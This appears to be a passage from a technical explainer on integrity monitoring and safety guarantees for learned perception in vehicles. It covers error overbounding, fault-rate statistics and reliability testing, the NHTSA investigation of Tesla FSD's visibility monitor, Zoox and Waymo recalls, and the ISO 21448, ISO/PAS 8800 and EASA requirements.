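Both transfers describe errors with a bell curve or a sum of bell curves. The algorithm relies on the far tail of the error distribution, where real errors differ most from a bell curve.

Suppose a network's error has a standard deviation of 1 m in 99% of images and 5 m in the other 1%. The overall standard deviation is 1.1 m. If the errors followed a single bell curve, they would exceed 5.33 standard deviations, or 5.9 m, once in ten million images. They actually exceed that bound about once in 425 images.

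Satellite engineers deal with this by overbounding, which means replacing the real distribution with a simpler one that has at least as much probability in its tails. For a bell curve, *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) uses the smallest standard deviation that gives the curve at least as much probability as the real errors below every negative value and above every positive one. In the paper's example, this standard deviation is 5 m, which raises the bound to 27 m from the 22 m that the real errors would require.

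Newer methods try to make the bounds tighter. The Principal Gaussian overbound fits two bell curves to the errors, one mainly for the core and one mainly for the tails, and bounds each region separately. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) applies this overbound to GPS and Galileo range errors in a method designed for several simultaneous faults, and shows that the overbound is tighter than a single bell curve when the tails are heavy. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) proposes bounding satellite navigation errors with a heavier-tailed curve.

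These methods could in principle take a network's errors as input. But an overbound is only as reliable as the sample used to compute it, and 1,261 validation images provide almost no information about errors that occur once in a million images.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds calibrated uncertainty for each image to existing YOLO-Pose networks without retraining them. These networks locate points such as a person's joints or a runway's corners. In the paper's landing application, a filter combines the camera's result with other sensors and requires a reliable Gaussian distribution for every image. The Gaussian fitted runway points much better than points in general images, which the paper attributes to the runways' more regular geometry and smaller number of hidden points.

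An overbound widens the protection level for every image to cover the bad ones, while a good uncertainty prediction for each image widens it only where necessary. Per-image prediction is clearly better for availability, but it depends on the network predicting high uncertainty for the bad images. A cautious developer could use both by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation and overbounding the result.

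The paper also tests leaving out uncertain points, which weakens integrity monitoring. With only three of the four corners, there are six coordinates for six unknowns, so the residual is always zero and the test cannot detect a fault.

### Unknown fault rates

Decades of monitoring show how often a satellite's clock jumps or its signal goes wrong, but no comparable record exists for a network that detects runway corners. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* assumes that the probability of a fault is 1 in 10,000 and that faults are independent.

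The result depends heavily on both the assumed fault rate and the assumption that corners fail independently. With four corners, two or more are faulty together in about six of 100 million images at the assumed rate, which is negligible. At a fault rate of 1 in 100, this happens in about six of 10,000 images, roughly 60 times the entire risk budget. Once each corner fails in more than about one image in 775, these unmonitored faults alone use up the budget, and no finite protection level meets the requirement. A single cause that shifts two corner estimates, such as glare at the far end of the runway, would have the same effect at a much lower fault rate.

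A developer can measure the fault rate by counting faults, but must first decide what a fault is. If a corner is four predicted standard deviations off, the network may have confused it with something else, which counts as a fault, or it may have found the right corner but predicted too small a variance, which counts as bad calibration. The algorithm treats these two errors differently.

### Errors that depend on the scene

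A satellite receiver can model how signal noise changes with factors such as the satellite's height above the horizon. A network's errors are harder to model because they change with rain, low sun, worn paint and details nobody has recorded. As with calibration, an average error over many images can therefore be wrong for the approach in progress.

One remedy is to restrict the conditions of use. Dario and colleagues define the range for their runway detector as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, up to 4° to either side and up to 10° of roll, among other limits. An aircraft can check these limits with its other instruments, but they cover only geometry, not glare or snow.

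A second remedy is to produce the missing data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, point out that LARD and similar datasets contain single labelled images, without controlled faults, continuous motion or a record of conditions. Their simulator flies an aircraft towards virtual airports and produces stereo images, motion-sensor data and the aircraft's exact position at every moment. A researcher can add a sensor fault or change the environment, repeat the same approach, and measure how far each detected runway feature is from where it should be. Each condition could then have its own error distribution. *PASS* supports research on landings in very poor visibility, but it doesn't compute a protection level or an integrity risk.

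A simulator can supply as many rare faults as needed, unlike real flights, but a network may not make the same errors on rendered fog as on real fog. Zhu and colleagues measure how closely their simulated airports resemble real ones of the same type, such as coastal or desert airports, but don't present the result as a safety threshold. Similar scenery is some evidence that the network will make similar errors, but it is weak evidence about the one image in a million on which the protection level depends.

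Researchers also differ on when to use the term. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes tracking vehicles in road tunnels with cameras, an acoustic sensor along an optical fibre, and satellite positions at the entrance and exit. It calls its error bound a "candidate" until tests establish its coverage, how often it wrongly indicates safety, and how quickly it raises an alert. By that standard, the bounds for runway corners are also candidates. Gupta and Gao tested coverage, at a risk of 1%, but not the time to alert.

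### Objects without a measurement

A satellite navigation receiver can calculate which satellites should be in view, and a landing system can use the fact that a runway has four corners. If a satellite or corner is missing, the software can identify which one and widen the error bound. A car has no list of the pedestrians it is about to meet, so it can't detect a missed pedestrian this way.

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no residual. The hypothesis "the detector missed someone" can be added to the list, but it has no slope. The protection level describes a position error in metres, and a missed person has no position error. This is why both transfers monitor the vehicle's position relative to a known runway or map rather than what else is on the road.

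Mapping the space around the vehicle partly solves this problem. *Integrity Monitoring of Multimodal Perception System for Vehicle Localization* (Balakrishnan, Rodriguez Florez and Reynaud) has each source of perception fill in a grid of the surroundings, then measures how well the grids agree to judge the data used for locating the vehicle. The same idea could apply to obstacles, with checks comparing grid cells instead of object lists. The requirement would have to change from metres to a rate, such as the number of occupied cells per hour that every source marks as free. Measuring that rate requires recordings in which someone has found the objects by other means.

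## What can integrity monitoring guarantee, and what can it not?

Integrity monitoring can guarantee an upper limit on how often a dangerous error occurs without a timely alert. The limit is valid only if the developer has listed the faults that matter and knows roughly how often they occur. It does not cover the vehicle's response, so a vehicle can receive a correct, timely alert and still crash because it responds badly.

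### The guarantee as a sum

Let *H*₀ stand for "no fault" and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on for the faults on the developer's list. An error is dangerous if it exceeds the alert limit. The guarantee is then

*P*(dangerous error without a timely alert) ≤ Σᵢ *P*(*H*ᵢ) × *P*(dangerous error without a timely alert | *H*ᵢ) + *P*(anything not on the list)

The last term counts every unlisted fault as a dangerous error without an alert, because no calculation in the monitor justifies a lower figure. The table applies the formula to the three distance sensors from the previous section.

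| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability of an undetected dangerous error if it is true | Contribution per ten million measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Almost 1 | 3 in ten million | 3 |
| One faulty sensor | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Two sensors faulty by coincidence (unlisted) | 3 in 100 million | Counted as 1 | 0.3 |
| An error that several sensors share (unlisted) | Unknown | Counted as 1 | Unknown |

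The 1 in 1,000 is calculated for the most damaging fault that the test could miss that often, so the developer doesn't need to know how large faults usually are. The 3 in ten million for ordinary noise is also calculated, but from an assumed noise distribution. The probabilities of a sensor fault and of a shared error come entirely from evidence.

A limit on the risk per measurement can also look much stricter than it is per hour. At ten measurements per second, a car makes 36,000 measurements an hour. If each is an independent chance of a dangerous error, a risk of six in ten million per measurement means one such error every 46 hours on average. Errors usually last for a while, so there are fewer independent chances. With one independent chance every ten seconds, the average interval grows to about 4,600 hours. Meeting a target of one dangerous error per ten million hours would still require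 a limit per measurement about 2,000 times stricter.

If developers see no fault in *n* independent images, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. The simulated runway study described earlier assumed one fault in 10,000 images for each corner. Supporting that rate would take 30,000 fault-free images. The 1,261 images used to validate a real runway-corner network could support a rate of one in 420 at best.

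A shared fault that moves several corners at once is harder to rule out. The monitor doesn't cover it, so it must be rarer than the study's entire risk budget of one in 100,000. Supporting that claim takes 300,000 images with no such fault, even if no other risk uses any of the budget.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to show by driving alone that a complete system fails less than once per ten million hours. If the true rate is exactly one per ten million hours, the probability of seeing no failure in *T* hours is exp(−*T*/10⁷). This has to fall to 5% for 95% confidence, so

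*T* = 10⁷ × ln 20 ≈ 30 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need a little over eight years to complete the required hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. The calculation holds only if the software and the mix of driving conditions stay the same throughout.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) concludes that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling number of failures during debugging, also need too much testing. Researchers have since tried to replace most of the test driving with prior evidence, simulation or decomposition.

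**Prior evidence** is whatever an assessor knows before the test, for example from design reviews or earlier versions. Suppose the assessor considers only two possibilities, a good system that fails once per 100 million hours and a bad one that fails just over once per ten million. By Bayes' rule, *T* hours without a failure change the odds to

odds of "good" afterwards = odds before × exp(9 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*)

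An assessor who starts 90% sure that the system is good needs 8.3 million hours to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs 33 million, which is no better than having no prior evidence. The saving therefore comes from the assessor's initial confidence, which someone has to justify.

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that an assessor who begins with no firm opinion and sees *t* hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance of another *t* hours without one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a cautious Bayesian method to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

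Simulation saves time by skipping uneventful driving. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 hours, and the target allows the system to fail in one cut-in out of 1,000. That is one failure per ten million hours, but 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure are enough to support the claim that the system meets the target. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters and then corrected for how rare these are. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The result depends on the simulated encounters being realistic, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

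Decomposition divides the target between parts that are easier to test, such as Mobileye's two separate channels. A monitor can divide it too. If the monitor misses only one module failure in 1,000, the module can fail once in 10,000 hours and the system still meets the target. Showing that the module is this reliable takes 30,000 hours. But someone also has to show that the monitor misses no more than one failure in 1,000, which requires about 3,000 module failures, all of them caught. If the module fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 natural failures takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the target directly.

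A monitor reduces the testing needed only if developers can estimate its miss rate without relying on ordinary driving. In satellite navigation, the estimate comes largely from geometry. For learned perception, developers can inject artificial faults, but they then have to argue that real faults resemble the injected ones.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

The longest public investigation of a monitor for learned perception concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

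On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. On 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The agency later alleged more specifically that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

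NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*), but the upgrade doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

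Tesla concluded that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Even if the update had changed the outcome of all three, by Tesla's analysis it would not have changed the other six crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

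The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate for the monitor, because there is no public data on how often FSD encountered poor visibility or how often the monitor gave a useful warning. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

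### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for many of the missing numbers in its 24 requests. The agency wants the monitor's counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. From the counts, NHTSA could calculate how often the monitor misses poor visibility in Tesla's test data, although the rate on the road could differ.

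Under another request, Tesla has to state separately how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and then how long it takes to alert the driver and to disengage. These intervals determine whether the alert comes early enough to be useful. Suppose a car at 60 mph is approaching a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 54 m before the brakes engage and 51 m while braking. The driver therefore needs the alert at least 105 m from the vehicle, or 3.9 seconds before impact at that speed. A driver who takes five seconds to look up and react needs it 6.9 seconds before impact.

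In dust that limits visibility to 50 m, an alert triggered by seeing the stopped vehicle would come too late at that speed, even for a driver who reacted instantly, so the monitor has to respond to the dust itself.

NHTSA also asks about every change Tesla made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any studies of how drivers responded. A less prominent alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also be slower to notice a correct warning.

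NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA wants to know which cars have it, how well it works and whether it would have helped in each crash.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for the request about false detections to 23 September after Tesla said it needed more time to compile the documents. No substantive reply from Tesla appears to be public. Nearly all of the 55 documents then on NHTSA's page for the preliminary evaluation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The investigation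 remained open in October 2026.

### The driver as fallback

Even a timely alert helps only if the driver is ready to respond. NHTSA wrote in July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2025, NHTSA had asked Tesla about messages implying that the system could operate safely without continuous supervision. The July letter lists 15 public statements for Tesla to explain, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

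Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash doesn't yet count as evidence against the monitor. But if the driver's account is true, a visual warning about the cameras would not have helped him unless something else woke him first.

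### Smoke, flooding and closed lanes

Driverless taxis have no driver to warn, so the software has to respond to danger by itself. The robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo reported several failures to NHTSA in 2026. The failures occurred at different points between recognising a danger and reaching safety.

Zoox's software did not recognise heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted on 16 July, an empty robotaxi encountered smoke on 20 June 2026 that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had marked off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July. The company found no other event of this kind, but the evidence is limited. The software had been on public roads since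 23 April, so even if all 105 vehicles had run day and night, they would have driven only about 209,000 hours, less than 1% of 30 million hours.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected flood water on the road ahead but responded wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

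Waymo didn't state how confident the software was that the water was impassable, or why it chose to slow down. Slowing is a sensible response to doubt if a closer look will resolve it. With floodwater it may not, because the surface often looks much the same whether the water is 20 cm or a metre deep. Better detection alone would not have solved this problem, because a vehicle that can't learn the depth before it enters has to stop on the basis of what it already knows.

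A third recall includes failures of both kinds. One Waymo vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix because the software did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

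Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police behind it, and eventually left the freeway. This is one passenger's account, but it fits Waymo's statement that vehicles could drive through freeway construction zones "at speed".

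The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA received the first version of the report on 17 June, and Waymo revised it on 2 July. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also expanded the help that remote staff can give. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

All 13 incidents took place on three days, because vehicles with the same software met the same roadworks. A million hours from a fleet that shares its software can therefore contain far less evidence than a million independent hours. For example, if every car passes the same 50 construction zones, the fleet has been tested on only those 50, however many hours it has driven.

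### The recalls of November 2026

The problem continued after the June update. Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first concerns vehicles that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 4,488 recalled vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

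In one incident, a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving throughout the US. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. The new incidents may have happened because the June update didn't fully work, or because these closures looked different from those it was designed for, but the published accounts don't show which.

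The second November recall concerns a vehicle that stopped as instructed but moved off too soon. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a police officer directing traffic on 8 May signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the vehicle moved off and collided with another car. The Straits Times gives the same outline and reports that Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November.

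Waymo had an earlier recall for the same kind of failure. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop sign. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed it. In both cases the software has to keep a record of why it stopped until it has evidence that the reason no longer applies, because checking the current camera image would not be enough. The same was true of the Zoox robotaxi that moved off beside a fallen e-scooter rider.

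### Alert, response and fallback

None of these companies has published a protection level or an integrity risk for the systems involved, so the cases don't refute any formal guarantee. They show that a lot still has to go right beyond what such a guarantee would cover.

| Case | Did the system recognise the condition? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility (under investigation) | Not at all, or too late | The driver received no alert, or one just before the crash |
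| Zoox, smoke | No | The vehicle entered the scene, stopped and left with remote help |
| Waymo, flood | Yes | The vehicle slowed but did not stop |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | No | The vehicles entered construction zones |
| Waymo, Bay Area lanes | No, or it gave priority to other hazards | The vehicles drove between the cones |
| Waymo, police officer | Yes | The vehicle stopped, then moved off too soon |

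A vehicle comes through a danger safely only if it recognises the danger in time, responds correctly and reaches a safe state. In symbols,

*P*(safe) = *P*(recognised in time) × *P*(correct response | recognised) × *P*(safe state reached | correct response)

Suppose these probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 95%. The vehicle is then safe in 94% of dangerous situations, ignoring cases where it escapes harm by luck. A perfect monitor would prevent only one of the roughly 60 failures in every 1,000 such situations. A developer who wants a guarantee for the whole system therefore has to measure all three probabilities, including how well the response works when several things go wrong together.

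How hard it is to find a correct response depends on how much information the monitor has. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops if that distance is shorter than its braking distance. The rule is simple because it doesn't matter what the obstacle is. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would hardly be usable, so its monitor has to distinguish a pedestrian from another moving vehicle. This requires the same kind of learned perception the monitor is supposed to check.

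The right fallback also depends on the type of failure. If a vehicle meets a kind of object its network has never learned, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery that relies on a better estimate, since there may not be one. The vehicle needs an action that is safe whatever the object is.

An aircraft that loses its position estimate during an approach can usually climb away and try again, but a car has no manoeuvre that is safe everywhere. Stopping is the right response to floodwater ahead, but it is dangerous in a fast freeway lane and can block firefighters. Remote help is a useful addition, but it takes time and a working connection. In the smoke case, the remote worker could help because the vehicle had already stopped.

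The companies' quickest remedy was to keep their vehicles away from the danger. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA required Waymo to amend the recall report because the final remedy was still under development. Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding active fires, and Waymo twice restricted freeway driving before halting it in November.

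Such restrictions reduce *P*(*H*ᵢ), the probability of the hypothesis in the sum, and leave the monitor unchanged. They work even if the perception module can't recognise the condition, because they rely on weather data and maps instead. But they reduce availability, and they can't help with a fire or a flood that no other source has reported.

### What the standards ask of monitors

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but can't cope with glare. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, set criteria for how much risk may remain, and keep looking for new triggers after release. If the system can't handle a condition, developers can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or hand control to the driver. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular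 kind of monitor.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification that adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles, treats a run-time monitor as one of several possible safety measures. Developers must use evidence about the component's data, design and tests to argue that it is safe, and keep checking that the argument holds once vehicles are on the road. After the May incidents, for example, Waymo would have had to revisit any claim that its software recognises construction zones.

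The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what to monitor. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to check that inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have demonstrated the system's performance, that outputs stay within set limits, and that users learn of any deviation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

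Aviation sets a maximum failure rate for satellite navigation of one in five million approaches. Neither ISO document sets a similar limit, so car makers have to choose their own target and defend it.
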